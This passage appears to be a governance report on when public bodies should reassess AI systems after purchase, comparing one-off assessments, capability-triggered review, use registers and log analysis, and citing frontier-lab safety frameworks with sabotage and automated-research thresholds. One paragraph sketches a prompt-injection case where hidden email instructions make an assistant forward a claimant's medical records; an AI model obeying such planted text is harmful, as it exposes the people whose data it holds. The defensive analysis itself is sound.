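At the IRS, by contrast, staff told the auditors that they had checked the quality of the data, but they had mostly not written down how. If they did the checks well, taxpayers may not have been harmed at first. But without a record, an auditor can't confirm that a check took place, and a new employee can't repeat it after the supplier replaces the model. IRS managers acknowledged that better documentation would make the work more repeatable and probably improve decisions about risk. Reassessment requires a record of earlier results because it compares new results with them.

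A buyer can make it harder for reviewers to copy last year's form by changing what they have to submit. Instead of ticking "no change", a reviewer could attach 20 summaries from the past month, the files they were made from and a count of the errors. The reviewer would probably also notice if some of the summaries concerned a kind of case that the original assessment didn't mention.

Lack of time is a weak excuse for the missed US deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024. That month, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) set minimum practices for AI that affects safety or rights. M-25-21 replaced that memorandum but kept many of its requirements.

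Lack of staff may be a better explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Department of Defense, GAO found that the office overseeing the department's AI faced workforce challenges, and recommended that it address them. An agency in that position will struggle to repeat assessments for every use, even if the form is short.

The objection is strongest for the many small tasks of a general assistant. A yearly assessment of every way staff draft emails would waste a lot of time. The council could instead monitor the assistant as a whole by checking a sample of its logs each month, and fully reassess only the uses that influence decisions about residents. The monthly check would still miss any use that doesn't appear in the logs.

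## Can a new capability serve as the trigger for review?

A monthly check of the logs can reveal a new use only after staff have begun it. Capability-triggered review can start sooner, because a new ability or permission reopens the assessment before anyone has found a use for it. If an administrator connects the council's assistant to the email system, the review is due the same day, even if nobody thinks of a reason to let it send messages until months later.

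Reviewing the system when it gains a new capability also gives the buyer fewer changes to watch. Staff might find hundreds of tasks for an assistant that can send email, but an administrator switches the function on only once, and the settings record it. Some of the largest AI developers have used the same idea since 2023 for much more serious risks.

### How developers decide when to look again

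In a safety framework, a developer names dangerous abilities in advance, tests its models for them and sets out what it will do if a model has one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy, contains four thresholds in its July version:

- significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage
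- the ability to replace the few world-class specialists whom a team would now need to develop new weapons of this kind
- enough independence, trust and access to sensitive assets that an AI system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automation that dramatically speeds up research in sensitive fields, for now measured only in AI research.

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research.

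OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI assesses models in response to releases and changes rather than on a fixed schedule. It assesses each new frontier model it plans to release, and reassesses an existing one if, for example, a significant new feature makes the old report inapplicable.

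Testing at fixed intervals has proved awkward. In the change log for its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished its tests three days after a three-month deadline. In 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months so its testers would not have to rush. Some of the earlier tests had also left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, and a model tested without them can look less capable than it is.

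It is also hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI research threshold in its policy at the time. But it said ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Despite its decision, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

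OpenAI reached a similar point in August with Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of tests had not shown that Astra could do this, but that the company could no longer rule it out. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

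For catastrophic risks, it is sensible to trigger a review whenever evaluators cannot rule out a dangerous capability, since a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. An ordinary office would find this trigger unworkable, because almost nobody can rule out that an assistant will make a harmful mistake.

The value of a threshold depends on what the company does when a model crosses it. Anthropic's older policy committed it to stop training a model at a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In February 2026, the company replaced that commitment with more flexible responses, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors pressed ahead. At the threshold for automated research, it now promises to pursue goals from a public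 roadmap. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that Anthropic does not treat those goals as hard commitments.

### The triggers in the EU code of practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models. A company that signs up to its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, carries out a full assessment before releasing such a model. The company also runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as after a set time, after a certain amount of training, or when more people gain access.

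After release, the company must update its report to the AI Office if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. This might happen because further training, new tools or more computation per answer has changed what the model can do, because customers are building the model into different kinds of product, or because of a serious incident. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's abilities have not changed.

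The code's mention of tools is useful to a buyer because tools can make a model more capable without further training. The code also treats a change of use as a reason for another review. But the developer sees use across all its customers, so it would be unlikely to notice that one council had begun using the model to rank job applicants.

### Why computing power is a weak stand-in for risk

The AI Act assigns these heavier duties partly by the amount of computation used in training. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as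 posing systemic risk.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that computation has practical advantages. A regulator can verify it and apply the same figure to every company. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

But the figure measures the computation used in training, and a developer can get the same ability with less. If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold, and adds a tool with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, on the scale that Davidson and colleagues used, the model performs that kind of task like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the threshold, but the model's training total has not changed. The total also leaves out the computation that a model uses later to work out its answers.

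Wang and colleagues add that computing thresholds can catch harmless systems, such as climate models. This objection has less force in the EU, where the threshold applies only to general-purpose models. It is harder to answer their other objection, that the total computing used to train a model is fixed at release and does not reflect how people use the model afterwards.

The threshold is defensible as a first filter for deciding which developers must run proper tests, but it is no use to a buyer as a trigger for review. The council's assistant may run on a model that is above the threshold from the first day, and connecting the assistant to the payments system adds nothing to the total.

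### When should a rule depend on the technology?

Wang and colleagues, who prefer rules about uses, would base rules on technical properties only as a last resort, if all three of these conditions hold:

1. Rules about uses and effects are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the existence or configuration of the technology.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh the harm it may do.

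They give nuclear power as an example of a risk that rules about consequences cannot handle. Punishment after a meltdown comes too late to prevent the harm, so regulators control access to the materials and prescribe how plants operate. Their example of a risk that comes from how a technology is configured is AI-generated intimate images of real people. A person can make these cheaply and in large numbers, and the harm is immediate, so a law might require filters in the image generator.

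Technical rules can also backfire. EU law on genetically modified crops covered plants altered by one particular method, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, to get crops with similar commercial traits. Wang and colleagues say the risks of these crops may be comparable or even greater. A developer could similarly design its training to stay just under a computing threshold.

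The opposing view is that review has to start from capability, because with some risks the first harmful use would itself be a disaster. A list of known uses would not include an attack on a water supply until someone had attempted one. Barrett and colleagues argued in 2023 that even ordinary impact assessments should look for factors that could lead to catastrophe. They expected both the potential for misuse and the difficulty of controlling AI systems to grow with capability, which is a good reason to monitor capability directly.

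Wang and colleagues agree with many regulators that catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, may justify rules about the technology. They disagree with those regulators about how much else should depend on such rules, and about crude measures like computation. Direct tests of a dangerous ability meet Wang and colleagues' conditions much better than total training computation does, since the tests at least check for the ability that people fear.

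### A model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, citing a sharp increase in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. A review triggered by customers' use would have had nothing to examine, because the model had no ordinary customers.

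The evidence supports some of the alarm. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, for example, the model completed simulated network attacks. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

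None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July policy concerns hacking, so the company seems to have acted on a capability that had no formal trigger. Anyone who draws up a list of triggers, including a buyer, should therefore allow a capability that isn't on the list to prompt a review.

In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. An office that upgraded its assistant to this model would also have received the hacking ability, limited by those safeguards. Its staff might have noticed only that the assistant wrote better letters. The person responsible for security would have had good reason to review which parts of the network it could reach.

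### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. One is that a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is that the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the usual rate, plausibly because AI is doing a substantial part of the research. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if normal progress multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

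On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before the filing said that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the document's statement concerned a single model and the filing's concerned the pace of the company's research.

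A good reason to act on expectations is that by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is months old. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it occurred.

Evidence from before November put the acceleration close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put it at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating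 AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed it.

A trigger based on expected capabilities comes early, but outsiders can hardly check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The material METR could not share included forecasts for future models. If METR can't publish the basis for such a judgement after months of special access, a council won't be able to reconstruct it.

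The council would not need to act on this announcement anyway. A customer using Claude on 10 November had the same product as the day before, and the risk Anthropic described concerned its own laboratory and the models it would build next.

### Four triggers that a buyer can observe

A buyer can watch for changes in its own installation without testing for dangerous capabilities.

| Trigger | Where the buyer can see it | What to check |
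|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The supplier's notice, the model name in the settings, or different answers to old test cases | Saved test cases, and any new abilities the supplier reports |
| A new tool or data connection | The administrator's settings | Everything the assistant can now read and do with all its tools together |
| Permission to act without approval | The approval settings | The worst single action, and whether staff can undo it |
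| Longer unsupervised runs | Time limits and records of actions | How much the agent can do before anybody looks |

Some contracts now require the supplier to give notice of a replacement model version or let the buyer test it first. The buyer's own administrator usually controls the other three changes, so the council can require a completed review before anyone changes the setting. It has no such control over when an employee thinks of a new use.

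Reviewers need to check tools in combination. An assistant that reads emails from the public is fairly safe if it cannot reach private files, and so is one that searches private files but receives text only from colleagues. If the same assistant does both and can also send messages, an outsider could hide instructions in an email that make the assistant forward a claimant's medical records. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An administrator who adds the three connections over six months and reviews each one alone could approve them all without noticing the danger.

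Approval limits the damage from one mistake. Suppose an agent sends 40 emails an hour and attaches the wrong file to every email. A caseworker who has to approve each message may catch the error in the first one. If the agent runs alone and somebody checks at the end of an eight-hour day, it will have sent 320.

A longer run also gives an agent more chances to go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects an error would finish about 13 per cent of 200-step tasks, compared with 61 per cent of 50-step tasks. A trial on short tasks is therefore a poor basis for letting the agent work overnight.

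Wang and colleagues wrote their three conditions for legislators, but a buyer can use them to decide which triggers justify a full review. Permission to send email without approval is a strong case. Nobody can list every message in advance, a wrong one may expose someone's medical history, the danger comes directly from the permission, and an afternoon's review is a small effort compared with that harm. A new model version in an assistant that only drafts letters is a weaker case, because most updates will change nothing that matters to residents. For these updates, the council can rerun its saved test cases and review further only if the results get worse.

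### Scales of autonomy

A buyer can place its agent on a published scale and review the agent whenever it moves up a level, rather than argue about each permission separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | The user's role | What this might mean for benefit letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The caseworker directs the work and asks for help with a paragraph |
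| 2 | Collaborator | The caseworker and the agent share the drafting and can take over from each other |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the caseworker for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes and sends letters while the caseworker can watch and stop it |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A council can run a very capable model at level 1 or give a mediocre one far too much freedom. This supports reviewing a change in an agent's permissions even if the model stays the same.

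Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use a more technical scale in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses which tools to run and whether to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people rise as users hand over more control. Administrators may find this scale easier to apply to a product's settings, but a caseworker will probably understand the role-based scale more quickly.

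Neither scale measures what is at stake. An agent that tidies calendars at level 5 is less worrying than one that prepares benefit payments at level 4. The formal role can also be misleading, because a caseworker who must approve 300 actions a day may soon click "yes" without reading and become an observer in practice.

Government guidance has begun to cover both how autonomously a system acts and what consequences its actions could have. In 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, published its *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, which links an agent's capabilities, such as running code or communicating with people, to particular risks and controls. A public body that adds a capability can look up which additional controls it needs.

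Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority followed in January 2026 with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to consider how much an agent can access and whether its actions are reversible, to limit its tools and data accordingly, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns that people tend to trust a system too much once it has performed reliably, which is the problem with the 300 approvals. The framework is voluntary, and it is too early to say whether organisations that follow it have fewer accidents.

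### The same assistant, now deciding claims

The council has used one fixed version of a model for a year to draft letters that tell claimants about decisions. A benefits officer with a backlog then pastes in a claim, asks whether the person qualifies, and gets a sensible answer. Within a month the officer is copying the model's verdicts into the case system and reading only the difficult files.

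None of the four triggers applies. The model, its tools and its permissions have not changed, and each exchange still takes less than a minute. On the scale of roles, the officer is still an operator who asks a question and receives text. But an error that used to produce a clumsy sentence can now leave somebody without money for rent.

The assistant was already able to judge claims when the council bought it. A general-purpose model has most of its abilities at purchase, but staff may take years to discover them, so a review triggered by new abilities comes too early to catch many new uses. The DOGE staff who used ChatGPT to sort humanities grants needed only a model that could read a short description and answer a question.

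The council could try to widen the trigger by requiring a manager's permission before staff rely on the assistant for a decision. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is a little similar, because it depends on how much people rely on a system and what the system can access, as well as on what it can do. But an administrator cannot enforce this rule through the settings when the officer types a question about a decision into the same box as a request for a letter. The manager will know that permission is needed only if the officer or a colleague reports the new use.

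## Can a register of uses keep up with what staff do?

If the benefits officer does report that the assistant now judges claims, somebody has to record the new use and decide whether it needs an assessment. A use register is meant for this. Each entry describes a use instead of a product, so one assistant can have a dozen entries. The council can write a one-line note for "drafts decision letters" and order a full impact assessment for "recommends whether a claimant qualifies".

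An assessor who works from the register will miss any use that isn't in it. Most of the evidence on how often that happens comes from the United States, where a 2020 executive order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI and Congress put the requirement into law in 2022.

### What US agencies must list

Under OMB's instructions for 2025, an agency lists a use as soon as it starts to buy or develop the AI, and lists it one last time after retiring it. AI inside other software counts, and an agency in doubt should include the use. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file. Basic and applied research is generally exempt too, unless the AI significantly influences decisions about individuals.

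The form has 23 general fields, though not every use needs all of them. Officials describe the problem, the expected benefits, the AI's outputs and the data behind it. They also name the supplier and say whether the use involves personal information and has a security authorisation.

The agency must answer nine more questions about each deployed high-impact use. It must say whether it tested the AI before deployment, completed an impact assessment and obtained an independent review. It must also describe the potential impacts and how it identified them. The remaining questions concern monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals, and feedback from users and the public.

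None of the fields records which tools or accounts the AI can reach, or which version of a model it runs on. If an agency let its assistant send email without approval, the entry could stay exactly the same. The timetable is also slow. Agencies had to file by 22 December 2025, and OMB only encourages them to update their public lists during the year, apart from changes needed for the high-impact deadline in April. An ordinary use that began on 23 December might not appear for another year.

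### Twenty common uses, reported together

OMB considers it "impracticable" to require a separate entry for every use of off-the-shelf AI, so it lets agencies certify 20 widespread uses collectively. These include drafting, summarising, coding, transcribing meetings, searching an agency's own information and using AI tools in word processors. An agency must still individually report any use it determines to be high-impact.

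It is easy to see why OMB did this. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Eric Ueland, a deputy director of OMB, as saying that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. If 10,000 people each found two tasks worth describing, one agency would have 20,000 entries, which is too many for anyone to read and over five times as many as the whole government listed that year.

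But a collective entry for summaries is as broad as "summarise documents" in the council's list, and covers both a think-tank paper and a disability claim. The Energy Department (DOE) publishes estimated licence counts for its collective categories, which is more than the instructions require. A licence count shows roughly how many people could use the AI in this way, but not whose affairs they summarise.

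The exception for high-impact uses is supposed to deal with this, and it can work only if somebody looks inside the category.

### How a summary becomes the basis of a decision

Under OPM's August 2026 memorandum on federal hiring, whether an AI use counts as high-impact can depend on how officials use the output. Suppose an AI summarises each applicant's documents against the criteria for a job, with references to the originals. If an official then reads the originals and decides on that basis, OPM generally does not regard the use as high-impact. If officials approve the AI's output without reviewing the originals, they must treat the use as high-impact, whatever review the procedure formally requires. The same applies if an official's recorded reasons merely repeat the AI's.

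A personnel officer might read all 60 application files in the spring but only the system's summaries in the autumn, when there are twice as many vacancies. The use has then become high-impact, but the collective entry would still look correct because "summarising" still describes it accurately.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards. OPM's test partly addresses this, since a human signature is not enough to pass it. However, the agency itself judges whether its officials read the files. An auditor could compare a sample of written reasons with the AI's summaries, but would first need to know that the summaries existed.

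The same thing has happened with medical notes. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, examined two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, that staff may use with patient information. The inspectors found 135 prompts on an internal site where employees share them, and 79 were clinical. According to TechTarget, 56 of those were for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarising a patient's care and 6 for other clinical purposes.

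The department had classed Ambient AI Scribe, a specialised tool for writing clinical notes, as high-impact, which triggered duties such as testing before deployment. It had not classed the chat tools as high-impact, although staff used them for similar work. Its leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. The department also lists "Summarization of Clinical Data" as a high-impact use, so the safeguards seem to have depended on whether somebody had set up the summarising as a project.

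The 79 prompts cannot show how often clinicians used them or whether any patient was harmed. The department could not have supplied that information either. VA OIG found that the department had no way to measure how widely staff used the chat tools for care, and no label for finding AI-written notes afterwards. The department has since accepted a recommendation to evaluate the tools as high-impact AI.

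### What the 2025 inventory contains

Agencies reported 3,611 individual uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of the high-impact uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside reconstruction of OMB's data file, gives the number at each stage.

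| Stage | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | The agency is buying or developing the AI | 1,479 |
| Pilot | Staff are trying it on a limited scale | 440 |
| Deployed | The AI is in regular use | 1,040 |
| Retired | The agency listed it the year before and has since stopped | 314 |
| Not stated | The entry gives no stage | 338 |

Fewer than a third of the entries therefore describe AI that an agency has said is in regular use.

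Sources disagree about how fast the total grew. Government Executive reports a rise of 105 per cent, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The lower total comes from the first release of the 2024 data, on 17 December 2024, which covered 37 agencies (Werner, 2024, *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*). A month later, *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025) still gave "more than 1,700". Some agencies probably filed late, and OMB added their entries afterwards. If so, the 69 per cent figure is the better measure, because it compares two complete years.

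Neither percentage measures growth in actual use. NASA's list grew from 18 entries to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that this was because it had changed its reporting, mainly by including research projects, and not because of any major change in its use of AI.

Agencies also disagree about what to count. A version of Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 of the individual entries, while some agencies put general chatbots on a separate list of commercial products. Readers cannot work out from either list how many federal offices use a general assistant for casework.

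### Presumed high-impact, then declared not to be

The 2025 file has a category for uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but that the agency decided were not. It contains 110 entries, or about one for every four that agencies accept as high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies justified the decision by saying that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She considers that definition extremely narrow.

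Some of the 110 are no doubt correct. A comparison of the two years also gives little sign that agencies dropped the higher-risk label wholesale. Among the uses that Brookings could match by name, agencies kept the label on 175, or 85 per cent of those that had carried it in 2024. They removed it from 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and added it to eight. The 32 include systems that help sort threats reported to FBI field offices, even though the order in which agents look at threats very likely has a significant effect on somebody's safety.

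The share of uses labelled high-impact varies widely between departments. Veterans Affairs labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact, and Health and Human Services labelled 2 of its 447. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and Health and Human Services mostly funds and regulates, but part of the gap probably comes from officials reading the definition differently.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. This question is better for a register because an official can answer it without guessing how much weight a colleague gives to a summary, and adding an extra entry takes little work. The agency could still reserve its full assessments for the uses that matter most. Canada's directive on automated decisions already works much like this.

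Many answers about safeguards are also blank. For each safeguard it checked, AI Analytics found no entry for about 71 per cent of the 445 high-impact uses. Agencies need to answer these questions only for fully deployed uses, so that figure overstates the problem. Among deployed high-impact uses alone, Brookings found that more than 85 per cent lacked at least some of the required information. When an answer is blank, the public has no way to tell whether the agency skipped the work or did it without reporting it.

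### What auditors found missing

Readers can't tell from a register which uses are missing, so the evidence on omissions comes from audits. GAO's review of the lists for 2022 found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of the 20 agencies that reported uses. Two agencies had listed things that they later decided were not AI.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) did worse. According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, the agency believed it had nothing to report for 2021 to 2023, although it was using machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans. Officials had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer. In 2024 they compiled an internal list of 21 uses, but the agency never published it. Nobody could explain why, because the people responsible had left without documenting their decisions.

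The SBA published its first inventory on 12 March 2026, six weeks after the deadline. It listed seven uses, but not the Palantir fraud pilot. Bracken reports that the agency's inspector general recommended, among other things, that the agency create a process for collecting uses from all its offices and follow it.

GAO also found tools missing from the inventory of the IRS, the tax agency. It recommended that the agency check the quality of inventory entries and communicate more clearly internally about what belongs there.

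A registered use may still not have passed the other checks. At the Department of Agriculture, auditors identified 82 uses of AI, 73 of which had no authorisation to operate, according to ExecutiveGov. The department's inspector general attributed this to a decision to deploy AI first and address security and governance later (USDA OIG, 2026).

Most of the uses these auditors found or missed were projects or products, with a manager and usually a budget. An agency that overlooks its own fraud model for three years is unlikely to notice when one officer starts asking a chatbot about eligibility. The inventory also does not account for AI deployed through DOGE, according to Brookings, so a researcher could not have relied on it to learn that ChatGPT was helping to pick humanities grants for termination.

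### Registers in Britain, the Netherlands and the EU

European registers mostly serve the public, who may want to know which algorithms affect them. They differ in what they require and in how a general assistant would appear in them.

| | What is compulsory | Size | A general assistant appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inventory | Yearly lists from most federal agencies | 3,611 entries for 2025 | Individually, or within the 20 common uses |
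| UK transparency standard | Records from central departments and some other public bodies, under government policy | 33 records in January 2025 | If it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or deals with the public directly |
| Dutch algorithm register | Nothing by law when it opened; ministries later committed to listing high-risk systems | Roughly 1,000 entries during 2025 | If the public body chooses to list it |
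| EU database | Entries from providers of most high-risk systems, and from public bodies that use them | No general duty until December 2027 | Only in connection with a high-risk use |

The British government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Each record describes what a tool does, how it fits into a decision and how people review its output. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the government for publishing only 33 records by that January. An assistant that civil servants use for internal drafting falls outside the standard, but it should come within scope if a caseworker starts to rely on its summaries.

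The Dutch register opened in December 2022 and grew much larger, mostly through voluntary entries, partly because municipalities take part. Its numbers are not comparable with the American ones, because ten councils that use the same product can make ten entries, whereas one American entry can cover the same product in many offices. Voluntary publication also tends to favour uses that an organisation is comfortable explaining.

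The EU database will come closest to recording uses in the relevant sense. Under the AI Act, a public body must register its use of most high-risk systems before that use begins, and it may not use a high-risk system that the provider has not registered. The public body's entry links to the provider's entry and includes summaries of the fundamental rights and data protection assessments. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

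This last rule would be a useful check for the city authority whose personnel team ranks job applicants. A careful manager would search the database for the assistant, find that it is not listed for recruitment, and stop. But the manager would have to know about the ranking to make that search.

### Can logs fill in the register?

All these registers depend on people filling in forms. If the organisation logs what staff type into an assistant, software can sort the conversations by task, and the register would no longer depend on anyone's memory or honesty.

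Anthropic described such a system, called Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model names and describes each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst sees the groups and their sizes without reading the conversations. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

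OpenAI and several economists used a related method for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Models sorted messages into categories so that no researcher had to read them, and the team compared the models' labels with human labels on a public set of conversations. The models' labels were more reliable for broad questions, such as whether a message concerned work, than for finer distinctions. Both projects mainly studied consumer accounts. An employer's logs would contain more jargon and more half-finished requests that make sense only to a colleague.

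An accuracy of 94 per cent on broad topics does not mean that the method would find a rare and sensitive use. Suppose the council's staff have 50,000 conversations a month, and in 50 of them the assistant recommends a decision about a resident. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would produce 45 correct flags and 999 false ones. About one in every 23 flagged conversations would be a real case. One person could review the flags each month, but they could not go into a register unchecked.

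Clio protects privacy by hiding small groups, because their members could be identified. It would therefore hide a personnel team of three that uses the system to rank applicants, which is a use the register should include. If the council lowers the minimum group size, its managers will see the team's use and will know whose it is.

Logs also record only what happens in the chat window, so they can show that an officer asked for a summary of a claim but not whether the officer then read the file. They don't cover what staff do through personal accounts on their phones.

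Veterans Affairs found a simpler source by chance, in prompts its staff had posted voluntarily to help one another. The inspectors learned from 135 of these prompts that people used general chat tools for clinical notes. A council could set up a page where staff share prompts and have someone read it every month. People would post the uses they were proud of and leave out the doubtful ones, but the page would cost almost nothing and involve no monitoring of individuals.

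### How much should an employer read?

A log of conversations with an assistant can be more revealing than a log of emails. Employees may ask the assistant to explain something they are embarrassed not to know, soften a complaint about a manager, or help them request sick leave. A system built to find new uses of the assistant would process all of these conversations.

European law allows employers to monitor staff within limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether his employer had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go. In a 2023 survey for Britain's Information Commissioner, 70 per cent of people said they would find monitoring by their employer intrusive.

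Monitoring meant to improve the register can also make it less accurate. As with a ban, an officer who expects trouble for letting the assistant judge claims can switch to a personal account, where the logs won't capture that use. There seem to be no published figures on how many people do this when their use of AI tools is logged.

But the claimants' interests count for more than they would in a private dispute between employer and employee. Claimants cannot take their claim to another council, and they may have lost a payment because of a summary that nobody checked. Public bodies may have to keep some of the material anyway. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains to US agencies how to decide whether prompts, outputs and audit trails are federal records.

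A reasonable compromise would be to sort the logs by department and task and give managers only the totals. If "judging eligibility" appeared in the benefits department's conversations, the person responsible for the register would ask the whole department about it instead of trying to identify the officer involved. The council would tell staff about the sorting in advance and promise not to use it for discipline, except in cases of serious misconduct. Anyone who reported a new use within a month of starting it would not be penalised.

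This would work in a benefits department of 80 people, but in a team of three, even a departmental total would practically identify individuals. For a team that small, the council would do better to ask every few months what staff use the assistant for, instead of using the logs.

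## Which approach catches which change, and at what cost?

None of the four approaches promptly catches all five kinds of change that follow a purchase, so most buyers will need to combine approaches. For example, a council that sorts the logs of its large departments and questions its small teams every few months is combining a use register with continuous reassessment.

| Change | One-off assessment | Continuous reassessment | Capability-triggered review | Use register |
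|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff find a new task | Missed, unless the assessor listed the task as foreseeable | Caught late, if reviewers ask staff or sample the logs | Missed: nothing in the system has changed | Caught late, once somebody reports it |
| The supplier changes the model | Missed: the assessor tested the old model | Caught late, when reviewers rerun old test cases | Caught if the supplier gives notice, otherwise missed | Missed: entries cover uses and not model versions |
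| An AI feature appears in existing software | Missed: there was no purchase to assess | Caught late, if the software is on the review list | Caught if an administrator has to switch the feature on | Caught late, once somebody lists it |
| An assistant gains tools or permissions | Missed: the assessor saw the old settings | Caught late, at the next check of the settings | Caught before the administrator makes the change | Missed: the entry can stay the same |
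| Advice becomes the main basis of a decision | Missed: the assessor assumed that people would decide | Caught late, if reviewers compare advice with decisions | Missed: no setting changes | Missed: "summarising" still looks correct |

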